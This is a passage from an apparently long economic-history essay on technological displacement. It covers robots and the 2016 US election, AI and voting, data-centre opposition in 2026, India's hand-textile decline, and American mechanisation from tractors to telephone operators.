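*exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × the national growth in its robots per 1,000 workers)*

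If a tenth of a zone's workers make cars, and car plants nationally add eight robots per 1,000 workers while other industries add none, the zone's exposure is 0.8 robots per 1,000 workers, which is close to the actual average.

Frey and colleagues then compared exposure with the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016. Each extra unit of exposure went with a gain for Trump of 2.0 percentage points before any adjustments, and 0.5 points after they adjusted for education, race, manufacturing jobs, competition from Chinese imports and differences between states. The estimate was 1.3 points when they used the mix of industries in 1980 as an instrument. They chose 1980 because local shocks shortly before the election can't have affected that mix. A second instrument, based on robot adoption in Europe, became too weak to be informative once they made the same adjustments.

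They used the 1.3 figure to calculate that, with almost no growth in robots, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote, or roughly 600 votes, and if she had lost that state, Trump would still have had a majority in the Electoral College. The last column below shows the result with the smaller estimate of 0.5.

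| State | Trump's actual margin | Margin with 95% less robot growth, using 1.3 | The same, using 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | +0.22% | −3.75% | −1.4% |
| Wisconsin | +0.76% | −0.26% | +0.3% |
| Pennsylvania | +0.72% | −0.01% | +0.4% |

With the smaller estimate, only Michigan switches and Trump still wins. The evidence that robots moved some votes towards him is reasonably good, but the claim that they decided the election depends on choosing the larger estimate. In an election this close, many other small influences could also have decided the result, as in the Commons vote of March 1831. Frey and colleagues' comparison of American workers since 1980 with British workers after 1780 is also weaker than it looked in 2018, because it relies on a fall in labour's share of income that Crafts has since disputed.

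Voters rarely blamed machines. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, review studies in which workers attribute their insecurity to trade and immigration. They also note that Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign, which centred on technological unemployment, never caught on. If people hurt by robots did turn to Trump, most were probably voting against something other than automation.

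### AI and politics so far

AI has not yet displaced workers on a scale that would allow a similar test. Antoniades and colleagues instead compared American counties by the growth in job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Where these advertisements grew faster, the Democratic vote rose between 2020 and 2024. The researchers think that moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for a local boom, and that educated newcomers added to its vote. Their headline figure, a gain of 3.4 points when the share of AI vacancies rises by about 0.1%, seems far too large for so few jobs to have caused directly. Counties with many AI jobs may have been moving towards the Democrats for other reasons. The study also can't show how people who lose out to AI will vote, because advertisements for AI skills identify the places that gained from it.

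European studies disagree about how workers' exposure to AI relates to their politics. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that workers in western Europe whose jobs were more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, which covers 26 countries, finds that exposed workers were more likely to support the radical right, partly because they blamed migration and had lost trust in politics. The two studies measure exposure differently. The second uses surveys from 2016 to 2022, almost all conducted before ChatGPT appeared, so its results can hardly be a reaction to today's AI.

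Expecting job losses may be enough to change political attitudes. In experiments in the United States and Britain, people who were told that AI replaces jobs trusted democratic institutions less, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. Such experiments show that a message can change answers given minutes later, but not whether the change lasts until an election. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was "rigged". The link was strongest among those who valued their work for purpose, companionship or status more than pay. The survey can't show whether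 fear of AI causes the pessimism or whether pessimists are more likely to expect harm from AI.

Americans' clearest political reaction to AI has been opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In the elections of November 2026, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Republican and Democratic areas voted much the same way. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their community.

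It is less clear how much this affected the contests for Congress, which the Democrats won. In the CBS poll more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their decision, but in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal only 1% said AI drove their vote. The results are compatible, because many people will call an issue important when a pollster asks about it but few will rank it first. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. This is little evidence that those records hurt them without the proportion among Republicans who kept their seats. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), political groups that favoured AI and were well funded with industry money struggled to turn their spending into victories.

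Voters' objections to data centres were mostly about electricity bills, water and the environment. Jobs came up indirectly. Focus group participants called the buildings "soulless" places where nobody works, and a Democratic adviser found young union members in Michigan afraid that AI would eliminate the careers they were training for. Opponents can stop a data centre at a local ballot, but no one votes on whether an insurance company installs software. The rioters of 1830 also attacked the machines they could reach.

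### When governments gave way

Governments used force against displaced workers most readily when those workers could not vote and had no allies who could. The Luddites, the Silesian weavers and the Chartists at Newport were all in that position. Hungry years made protest more likely but did not make governments more generous to protesters.

Reform came when unrest coincided with organised pressure from people whose demands the government could accept, and when one party already wanted the change. The Whigs of 1831 had supported a wider franchise for years before the barn burnings in Kent. Even then the benefits went to the protesters' better-off allies, and rural labourers did not get the vote until 1884. Working people won protection once they had votes, strong unions or both, but most handloom weavers had died by then.

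Where everyone can vote and unions have weakened, people who have lost out to robots have turned to parties that promise to protect them from foreigners. Such votes can change governments, but there is little sign that they have brought help aimed at people displaced by machines. Workers who lose out to AI would already have the vote, and many would have more education and money than any group in these episodes, so they should find allies more easily. But voting helps them only if some party has a remedy to offer. When asked after the 2026 elections what politicians could do for the young union members in Michigan, the adviser who had listened to them suggested training and rules about layoffs, and admitted that nobody had a robust answer yet.

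## What happened to textile workers in India when British machine-made cloth arrived?

India's spinners and weavers faced their strongest competition from the mills of Lancashire. Britain also governed India, through the East India Company until 1858 and directly afterwards, and these workers had no party to represent them and no vote for the Parliament that decided trade policy for both countries. Machines ruined trades in Britain too, but the mills' profits and new jobs at least stayed in the country, where reformers and tax collectors could reach them. The profits and jobs from the Lancashire cloth that ruined weavers in Bengal did not stay in India. This makes India the closest precedent for countries that will buy AI from foreign companies. Historians call the decline of India's hand textile trades deindustrialisation, and they disagree even about when it happened.

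### From exporter to importer

In the early eighteenth century India was one of the world's leading cloth exporters. By the middle of the nineteenth it had lost all of its export market and much of its home market, mainly to Britain, as Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008) describe in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*. Britain had restricted the sale of Indian printed cottons from 1701 to protect its wool and silk trades. From the 1780s spinning machines let British weavers make fine muslins like those that had come from Bengal, and in 1817 the East India Company stopped buying cloth at Dacca, the centre of Bengal's muslin trade.

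British cloth was slow to reach India in large quantities. In 1820, India still exported slightly more cloth than it imported. Its net imports were 198 million square yards in 1840 and 1,332 million in 1880. By then, railways and steamships had made it cheap to carry cloth inland.

The loss of India's cloth exports is well known, but Roy (2011), in *Consumption of Cotton Cloth in India, 1795-1940*, estimates that they made up only 1 to 2% of the country's cloth output in 1795. Losing them could still ruin a town. According to Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, an Oxford thesis, about 25,000 weavers and 80,000 spinners made the cloth that Dacca sold elsewhere in 1776. By 1846 the number of looms had roughly halved and more than nine-tenths of their yarn was machine-made abroad, so most of the spinners must have lost this work.

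### How many people lost their work, and when

India had no national census until 1872, so historians estimate the number of textile workers from the cotton crop. Roy's calculation of hand-spun yarn works like this:

*hand-spun yarn = (acres of cotton × 90 lb an acre − cotton exports) × 0.9 × 0.75*

The factor of 0.9 allows for cotton that went into quilts and other uses, and the factor of 0.75 allows for waste in spinning. In 1860 farmers grew about 5.04 million acres of cotton and merchants exported 204 million lb, which gives 168 million lb of yarn. Nagar divides this by 37 lb, his estimate of what one woman spun in a year of full-time work, and gets 4.5 million spinners. His estimates for other years follow, in millions of full-time jobs. The shares use Roy's population figures.

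| Year | Hand spinners | Handloom weavers | Both, as a share of the population | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 4.35 | 2.65 | 3.4% | 0 |
| 1840 | 3.84 | 2.55 | 3.0% | 0 |
| 1860 | 4.54 | 2.57 | 3.1% | 0 |
| 1880 | 2.89 | 1.68 | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| 1900 | about 0.8 | 2.84 | 1.2% | 0.16 |
| 1920 | about 0.8 | 2.43 | 1.0% | 0.31 |
| 1940 | 0.81 | 2.10 | 0.7% | 0.53 |

By these figures, about 3.7 million spinning jobs disappeared between 1860 and 1900. Many women spun only part of the time, so more people than that lost some income. But the loss was smaller relative to population than Britain's. Hand spinning provided full-time work for about 2% of Indians in 1860, compared with roughly 6% of the British in the mid-eighteenth century.

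The early figures are uncertain. The official returns for 1860 showed only 3.44 million acres of cotton, but Roy raised this total because the figures for southern and central India looked far too low. With the original acreage, the same formula gives 71 million lb of yarn and fewer than two million spinners. For 1820 and 1840 he had no national returns and assumed from a survey of western India that the acreage had hardly changed, so the steady employment before 1860 partly reflects that assumption.

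Clingingsmith and Williamson date the greatest deindustrialisation to about 1750 to 1860, just before Nagar's figures start to fall sharply. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a trade can keep its workers and still shrink as a share of a growing population. But the share in the table also falls mostly after 1860. Nagar separately estimates that weavers in Bengal, the region at the centre of the debate, used 23 to 25 million lb of yarn a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, nearly 30 million for some decades after the Company took power there in 1757, and still about 25 million in the 1820s and 1830s. The big fall came after 1861. A date after 1860 has better support, at least for the number of jobs, though fine spinners in places like Dacca had lost theirs decades earlier.

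### Why spinners lost more than weavers

Mill yarn was stronger and more even than hand-spun yarn, and Indian weavers were glad to buy it. But before 1880, imported cloth explains the decline of hand spinning better than competition from Indian mills does. Cloth imports grew by about 500 million square yards between 1860 and 1880. Weaving that much cloth by hand would have taken almost 100 million lb of yarn, and hand spinners' output fell by 61 million lb over the same period. Indian mills, which multiplied around Bombay from the 1850s, can't have done much of the damage in those years, since by Roy's figures India exported 67 of the 81 million lb of yarn they spun in 1880. Nagar thinks the mills clearly caused the collapse of hand spinning, because India's total output of yarn never fell, and he is probably right about the years after 1880.

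The number of handloom weavers fell by up to 900,000 over the same twenty years, about a third of the total. Nagar blames this partly on imports and partly on power looms in India's own mills, which wove about 124 million square yards in 1880 and none in 1860. Weavers also ran short of cotton. When the American Civil War cut off supplies from the southern states, British mills bought Indian cotton instead, and weavers had to pay exorbitant prices for what remained, according to NCERT's *The Age of Industrialisation*, an Indian school textbook. The price stayed high after the war because foreign mills had by then adapted their machines to the short fibres of Indian cotton.

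But handloom weaving didn't die out as it did in Britain. Power looms were fast only when weaving plain cloth. Patterned or coloured cloth required frequent stops to change the thread, and a cheap handloom could weave it just as well. Many men wore a plain white dhoti (a length of cloth wrapped around the waist), which suited the power loom, but women's saris were usually decorated. Roy estimates that a 10% price rise reduced sales of handloom cloth by only about 1.4%, but sales of imported cloth by about 15%. He had to infer handloom prices from the cost of cotton and yarn, so these numbers are rough, but they fit the way people dressed. Roy's *The Crafts and Capitalism* (2020) argues that skilled handwork helped to make modern India.

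How far the number of weavers recovered after 1880 is uncertain. Nagar's estimate of 2.84 million for 1900 would be the highest number in the table. He replaced Roy's output figure for that year with one for 1901–2, because plague in Bombay had disrupted the mills that supplied weavers with yarn. With Roy's figure and the same output per weaver, there would have been about 1.6 million weavers in 1900 and no recovery. Nagar's choice is reasonable because a plague year is a poor benchmark, but the 1900 peak is too uncertain to carry much weight. Nagar's journal article *Indian deindustrialization revisited* (2026) addresses the same questions.

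From 1900 to 1940, by his estimates, handloom output rose by 70% while the number of weavers fell by a quarter. Imports cannot explain the fall, because India was raising its tariffs and buying less foreign cloth. Weavers were adopting the flying shuttle, a simple device used in Britain since the eighteenth century that let one person weave much faster. People bought little more handloom cloth when it got cheaper, so fewer weavers could meet the demand. In one town in central India, after officials handed out flying shuttles and the price of cloth fell, the weavers' caste resolved to burn the new shuttles and go back to the old kind.

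### Cheap cloth, colonial rule or expensive grain?

Clingingsmith and Williamson trace part of the decline to causes inside India. In their account, the Mughal empire broke up in the eighteenth century, droughts became more frequent and grain became expensive. Weavers spent most of their income on food, so they needed higher money wages to eat as well as before, and this made Indian cloth less competitive abroad before Lancashire's mills reached full strength. After about 1810 the main pressure came from world prices. British cloth became cheap relative to the crops India could export, so land and labour moved from textiles into farming.

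The first half of this story could help explain why India lost its export markets, but it explains less of the loss of employment, because exports were a small part of output. Nagar doubts that the Mughals had done much for farming, and points out that Bengal's use of yarn held up in the decades when expensive grain should have reduced it. Roy found too little evidence to decide either way. He adds a different local cause, the warfare around 1800, when landlords stopped travellers every few miles to demand tolls and cotton could hardly move across central India.

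The older explanation is British rule. In 1853 Marx blamed "the British intruder who broke up the Indian handloom", and *‘Deindustrialization’ Revisited* (2008) traces the controversy to that phrase. The University of Delhi teaching text *Trade and Industry* gives a modern version. It accepts that crafts declined wherever machine industry developed, but argues that no adequate modern industry replaced them in India because British goods sold under colonial conditions that favoured foreign manufacturers. Trade policy gives this explanation considerable support. Britain had protected its own cotton industry while it was young, yet British cloth entered India almost free of duty for most of the nineteenth century. From 1896 until the mid-1920s, the government in India also taxed cloth from Indian mills to cancel the advantage they got from a small import duty.

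But by the early twentieth century India had one of the largest cotton mill industries in the world, and its yarn displaced hand spinners in China as Lancashire's had in India. Nagar calculates that India's yarn exports in 1900 equalled the output of 6.5 million Chinese hand spinners. This happened although Britain did not rule China, so hand spinning would have disappeared from India under any government that allowed machine-made yarn.

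Nagar also uses a simulation to separate the effects of trade and technology. In a simulated India that never trades or gets machines, 4.7 million people work in weaving in 1900. If India still doesn't trade but its own mills adopt modern machinery by 1880, the number is 3.2 million. The actual number in 1900 was 2.9 million. Nagar therefore attributes 1.4 million of the 1.8 million lost jobs to technology and 0.4 million to trade.

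The simulation's second version understates the importance of trade because it assumes that Indian mills would have had their machinery anyway, when they imported almost all of it. For the years before 1880, when India had few mills, the simulation attributes the entire loss to trade. Weavers undersold by Lancashire power looms lost their work to both technology and trade, so the share attributed to each depends on how soon India would have built its own mills if it had been closed to trade. Most hand workers would probably have lost their work to machines in any case, and colonial rule had more influence over who owned those machines.

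### Were the displaced workers left destitute?

The most famous evidence of mass death is a sentence in Marx's *Capital*, credited to India's Governor-General in 1834–35, about the bones of cotton weavers bleaching the plains of India. Nobody appears to have found it in the papers of Lord William Bentinck, who held the post, and it doesn't fit the trade records. Even in 1840, imports supplied only about 16% of the cloth that Indians used. The popular story that the British cut off Bengali weavers' thumbs also has little support. It seems to come from a 1772 book by William Bolts, a former East India Company merchant, who wrote that some silk winders had cut off their own thumbs to escape forced work. His account is evidence that the Company's agents treated workers brutally, but it has nothing to do with machines.

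Better evidence on earnings comes from 593 historical reports of what weavers earned, which Nagar converts into kilograms of rice. On average, weavers' earnings didn't fall between 1800 and 1940. A weaver who kept making plain cloth in competition with imports would have lost heavily between 1840 and 1880, but most switched to other kinds of cloth or already made them. But the average leaves out people who gave up weaving, who were the most likely to have become poor. Earnings were also very low throughout, because weavers with ordinary skills could earn little more than farm labourers. Nagar thinks so many Indians kept weaving by hand because they were poor and had few better choices.

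Some of the weavers who left the trade became labourers. NCERT quotes the 1872 census report for the Central Provinces, which found that the Koshtis, a caste of fine weavers, had "fallen upon evil times" and moved in large numbers to Berar to work for a daily wage. Berar grew cotton, and its farmers were doing well from exports. This supports Roy's view that the worst job losses came when farming could absorb some of the displaced workers. But craftsmen who worked for themselves lost their independence when they became hired hands, even if the pay was similar, and the report's tone doesn't suggest that it was.

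Spinners had fewer choices. Spinning had paid very badly, so its loss looks small in national income, but women whose families forbade them to work outside the home could spin at home. Indian mills mostly hired men. Women kept spinning until the price of yarn had fallen a long way, which suggests they had little other work available.

Famines killed millions of Indians in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. People who had left weaving for day labour were especially vulnerable, since they had no crop of their own and lost their wages when the harvest failed. People who still wove were also at risk, because families who can barely afford grain stop buying cloth. Nobody knows how many of the dead were former textile workers, or whether they would have lived if they had kept their trade, so a link between machine-made cloth and famine deaths is plausible but unproven.

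Other Indians gained, as average use of cotton cloth rose from about 5 square yards a person in 1820 to 15 in 1940. The poor gained much less. In 1930s surveys that Roy uses, rich peasants in Bihar bought 22 yards each and poor peasants bought 3.9, about as much per head as a Madras labourer's family had bought in 1810.

### Buying AI from abroad

Gupta and Singh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Transformation*, a policy paper from the Indian think tank EGROW, compare this history directly with AI. They write that the winners in the colonial period were in Manchester, and ask whether the winners from AI will be in Silicon Valley or in Indian towns. About 72% of India's workers have informal jobs, without contracts or insurance, and the country has no large-scale unemployment insurance. A data-entry clerk in Pune who loses her job to software may therefore have nothing to fall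 back on, while one in Ohio can claim benefits. Gupta and Singh expect India's outsourcing firms, which handle calls and paperwork for foreign companies and employ more than five million people, to cut 20 to 30% of their staff by 2028, but they give little explanation of how they reached this forecast.

*Here's why India should look back 300 years to learn a lesson*, a Business Standard column by Andy Mukherjee, likens the outsourcing industry to India's lost textile trade. Its wage evidence comes from Acemoglu and Johnson and concerns British handloom weavers, not Indian ones. The comparison of the industries is better, because outsourcing workers, like Dacca's muslin makers, depend on distant customers. The muslin makers lost theirs when those customers could get the work done by machine at home.

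India's experience also suggests that domestic ownership of the machines doesn't protect jobs. Bombay's mills kept profits in the country, but they eliminated what remained of hand spinning, and mill jobs were unevenly spread. In 1939 the region around Bombay had nearly 60% of all cotton mill jobs, while Bengal had 5%. Gupta and Singh report a similar pattern in AI, with more than 70% of India's new AI jobs in its largest cities. Still, many Indians would gain from cheap foreign AI, as weavers gained from cheap yarn, provided that the software does only part of their work. Handloom weavers survived because machines made patterned cloth badly, but Gupta and Singh say that AI-driven looms can now copy Varanasi silks at a fraction of the cost.

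The hardest problem for a country that imports AI may be paying for relief. The tax revenue that Amodei counts on for income support will go mostly to the countries where AI companies book their profits. India can now tax or restrict foreign AI services, whereas it could not freely tax Lancashire's cloth. When India had high tariffs, between 1920 and 1940, cloth imports fell by about 60% and the output of Indian mills more than doubled, but the number of handloom weavers kept falling.

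## Why did twentieth-century mechanisation not cause lasting mass unemployment?

Indian spinners lost their work in a poor economy with few other jobs, whereas machines took over most American farm work while the economy was growing fast. Between 1910 and 2000, farming's share of American workers fell from about a third to about 2%, yet unemployment was about 6% at the start of that period and 4% at the end. Mass unemployment came only in the 1930s, and it did not last. These national figures don't show what happened to the people whose jobs disappeared, many of whom did worse than the young people who started work a few years later.

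### Tractors and cotton pickers

| Year | Farm workers (millions) | Tractors on farms (millions) | Cotton picked by machine | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 13.6 | almost none | none | 5.9% |
| 1930 | 12.5 | 0.9 | none | 8.7% |
| 1940 | 11.0 | 1.6 | almost none | 14.6% |
| 1950 | 9.9 | 3.4 | under a tenth | 5.3% |
| 1960 | 7.1 | 4.7 | half | 5.5% |
| 1970 | 4.5 | 4.6 | almost all | 4.9% |

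American farms lost most of their workers while other employers were hiring. Between 1910 and 1930 farmers bought more than 900,000 tractors, but farm employment fell by only 1.1 million. It fell by 5.4 million between 1950 and 1970, when unemployment averaged about 5% and the rest of the economy added millions of workers. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode estimated in 2001 that by 1960 the tractor was saving the labour of 1.7 million workers a year, equal to about a quarter of the farm jobs lost since 1910. Combine harvesters and other machines saved additional labour, and many people left farms because city jobs paid better.

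Between 1930 and 1940, the number of southern sharecroppers, who worked a landowner's fields for a share of the crop, fell from 776,000 to 541,000. Tractors contributed to the fall, as did a federal programme that paid landowners to plant less cotton. The displaced families had few places to go because the Depression had left so many people in the cities out of work.

The mechanical cotton picker arrived in better times. At a 1944 demonstration in Mississippi, described in Nicholas Lemann's *The Promised Land*, each machine picked about 1,000 pounds an hour, while a good field hand could pick 20. The economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev later estimated that rising pay elsewhere caused nearly four-fifths of the decline in hand picking, and cheaper machine picking only about a fifth. Their estimate is consistent with the migration of millions of Black southerners to northern and western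 cities, where they could earn far more. It fits the experience of those who stayed less well. In 1967, when the federal minimum wage first covered farm workers, many planters in the Mississippi Delta replaced their remaining hand labour with machines and weedkiller. Senators Joseph Clark and Robert Kennedy toured the Delta that April and found children who did not have enough to eat.

Not everyone in the next generation found work either. The economist John Cogan found that the share of Black teenage boys with a job fell from nearly half in 1950 to just over a quarter in 1970, mainly because southern farms stopped hiring them. This barely affected the national unemployment rate, but the loss of work for this group was lasting.

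### Telephone operators

In 1920 one in 25 young, white, American-born working women was a telephone operator, connecting calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the network, replaced operators with dial telephones in more than half of it. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the effects in *Answering the Call of Automation*. This is the clearest of the American cases because one machine took over one job and each city switched on a known date.

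They found the dates in AT&T's archives and in more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with some 2,600 that did not. Family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records helped them follow individual women, who usually changed their names when they married. They were able to find about 27,000 operators again ten years later, and compared most of these with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

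Telephone operators whose city switched to mechanical dialing were 8 percentage points less likely than operators elsewhere to still be operators a decade later, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. The ones who kept working were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the occupations of similar operators elsewhere. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that a year later the telephone companies had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33. The other 27 had apparently found no work.

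Young women who started work after the switch fared better. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80% almost at once, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of young women with a job. The switch removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of all the young women in the group, and the estimated change in their employment was a gain of 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Taken alone, that estimate can't quite rule out that every lost job left one more young woman without work.

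The kinds of work the women found make it unlikely that the lost jobs went entirely unreplaced. Among young women with jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share of typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 and that of restaurant workers by 0.8. Some increase elsewhere was automatic because shares must add up to 100, but restaurant work grew more than ten times as much as its size would predict. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might now hire a "medical stenographer", a job title that dates from these years. The youngest women were the most likely to end up in restaurants, and the average pay of the occupations they entered fell by about 2%.

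Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for young women, who had become easier to hire. Cheaper telephone calls did not create these jobs, because AT&T usually raised its prices when it switched a city to dial service. The new hiring depended on the economy, and in the cities where the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch.

### Computers in the office

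Computers spread through offices from the 1960s, and from about 1980 they took over much of the routine typing, filing and bookkeeping. The economist David Autor calculated that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs, which paid mid-range wages, fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Imports and robots account for part of the fall.

Bank tellers are an example of an office job that survived automation for a time. According to the economist James Bessen, cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average city branch from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened 43% more of them in cities, which kept the total number of tellers almost steady (13 × 1.43 is about 18.6, compared with 20 before). When customers later began to bank on their phones, banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell from about 550,000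 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023.

Guido Matias Cortes followed American men through a survey that began in 1968. He found that the most able routine workers became managers and professionals, while the least able moved into low-paid manual services. Pay grew more slowly for men who stayed in routine jobs than for those who stayed in other work. In a later study, he and two colleagues found that younger people with little education were less likely than their predecessors to get a routine job, and more likely to be in a low-paid service job or out of work.

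Schneider and Vipond describe the digital technologies of these decades as mainly helping workers rather than replacing them. That description fits engineers and accountants better than typists. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70% of the change in America's wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to automation of the routine tasks that some groups specialised in. Men who had not finished high school earned about 15% less in real terms in 2016 than in 1980. So computers did not cause mass unemployment, but they probably helped make some workers poorer for decades.

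### Industrial robots

The strongest evidence that machines reduced total employment concerns robots. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. American industry added about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period, so robots reduced employment by roughly 400,000 jobs, while total employment grew by about 27 million. Robots were too few, and too concentrated in car plants and a handful of other industries, to have a larger effect.

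The study measures effects by place, so it can't show which people lost out. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues followed individual workers in Germany, which has many more robots for its size than the United States. They found that each robot removed about two factory jobs, that new service jobs made up for the loss, and that most existing workers stayed with their employers, although often in different tasks. The harm fell mainly on young people, because factories hired fewer of them. Germany's strong unions and works councils probably protected those who already had jobs. American telephone operators had little such protection, and the older women among them were hurt most.

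### What absorbed the workers

One reason unemployment stayed low is that machines spread slowly. An inventor built the first automatic telephone exchange in the early 1890s, but AT&T adopted the technology only around 1919 and finished converting its network in 1978. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. When change is slow, an occupation can shrink with few layoffs because employers don't have to replace everyone who leaves. Turnover among telephone operators was as high as 40% a year, so AT&T could have cut its staff largely by hiring fewer women. The number of American farm workers fell by less than 1% a year between 1910 and 1950, and retirement alone can shrink an occupation faster than that if few young people join it. Between 1950 and 1970, however, the number fell by almost 4% a year, which is one reason the cotton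 regions suffered.

Demand affected employment at least as much as the pace of technological change did. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, cite the economic historian Alexander Field's finding that 1929 to 1941 was the most technologically progressive period of its length in American history. It was also the period with the worst unemployment. Productivity grew even faster between 1940 and 1970, but unemployment was low for most of that time. If better machines were enough to cause high unemployment, both periods should have had it. Spending was higher in the later period, first by the wartime government and then by households buying cars, houses and appliances.

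Schooling took young people out of the labour market and prepared them for different work. About 9% of American 18-year-olds finished high school in 1910 and about half in 1940. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 20, the share at work fell from 45% in 1920 to 28% in 1940. Those who stayed at school learned to type and keep accounts, which prepared them for clerical work, a fast-growing field. Among women employed outside farming, the share doing white-collar work rose from about a fifth in 1900 to nearly half in 1950.

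People also worked less. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) reports that a worker in the rich western economies worked about 2,950 hours a year in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. If hours had stayed at the 1870 level, about half as many people could have done the work of 1998. Shorter weeks, longer holidays and the politics that secured them therefore did much to keep twentieth-century unemployment low. The extra leisure was not shared equally. Between 1965 and 2003 it grew by almost ten hours a week for Americans who had not finished high school and by less than one hour for graduates, partly because the less educated had less work.

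Government programmes kept some of the damage out of the unemployment rate. Vickers and Ziebarth describe disability insurance as one of America's most important responses to the loss of factory jobs, although Congress had not designed it for that. People who draw it are not counted as unemployed because they are not looking for work. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who are neither working nor looking for work has risen from about 3% in 1964 to about 11% today.

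### New kinds of work

Autor and colleagues looked for new job titles in a census index of about 30,000, counting a title as new if the previous edition had no equivalent. "Tattooers" entered in 1950, "hypnotherapists" in 1980 and "conference planners" in 1990, according to SciTechDaily, although all three existed earlier in smaller numbers. The census doesn't record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues estimate employment in new work from the share of each occupation's titles that are new. A rare new title can therefore count for as much as a common one, so the estimate that 60% of people work in titles added since 1940 is approximate.

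To learn why new job titles appear, Autor and colleagues compared the wording of patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers in an occupation performed, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. A letter-sorting machine would count as automation for mail clerks, and a better solar panel as augmentation for the electricians who install panels. Occupations with more augmentation patents gained new titles and more employment. Demand for labour fell in occupations with more automation patents, and this fall has been larger since 1980.

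New work has also shifted away from middle-paid jobs, according to Autor and colleagues. From 1940 to 1980 it was mostly in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs, and since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. A farmer's daughter could become a typist in 1950 after finishing high school, but by 1990 her own daughter was more likely to need a degree to do as well as she had.

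Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate from industry data that between 1947 and 1987 automation lowered the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017 automation lowered it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35%, a net loss of about 10% over thirty years. They infer these figures from changes in labour's share within industries, so anything else that lowers that share, such as weaker unions, can be mistaken for automation. Even so, the evidence from job titles also indicates that new work no longer made up for automation as fully as it had.

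### Earlier alarms

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that by 2030 people would be four to eight times better off and would need to work only about 15 hours a week. He expected technological unemployment to be only a temporary problem along the way. Average income in Britain has already risen more than fourfold, as he predicted. His forecast for hours looks less odd given how the working week was shrinking at the time. The American factory week fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and Mokyr and colleagues calculate that at the same rate it would have reached about 25 by 2015. But people chose to buy more with much of their extra income, and the fall in weekly hours slowed.

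During the Depression, more economists blamed machines for unemployment. Ewan Clague, who later ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, wrote in 1935 that workers would lose jobs faster than employers could absorb them, and that only "age and death" would remove the surplus of older workers. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Labor Department, answered in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines". She turned out to be right. Unemployment fell from about 25% in 1933 to just over 1% in 1944, even though the machines remained in use and had improved.

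In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines were creating almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less labour, and it called for a guaranteed income for everyone. It set no date but treated the change as already under way. Unemployment then fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. Computers at the time could calculate payrolls but not read a letter, while a tax cut and the Vietnam War raised demand. The memorandum also pointed out that Black unemployment was twice the white rate, a real problem that the cotton picker had made worse.

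Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) cited a union leader's forecast that within thirty years 2% of the world's workers could produce all the goods needed. Thirty years later, about half of the world's workers are still in farming and industry.

### What a record of false alarms is worth

Past alarms about mechanisation were false only if judged by national unemployment. This makes them weaker evidence against the next alarm than many people think. A hand spinner who feared the spinning jenny, or a Delta cotton picker who feared the machines, was right. Mokyr and colleagues accept that many displaced workers suffered badly, but doubt that machines caused large-scale unemployment in the Industrial Revolution. They were writing before Schneider estimated how many women had lost spinning work.

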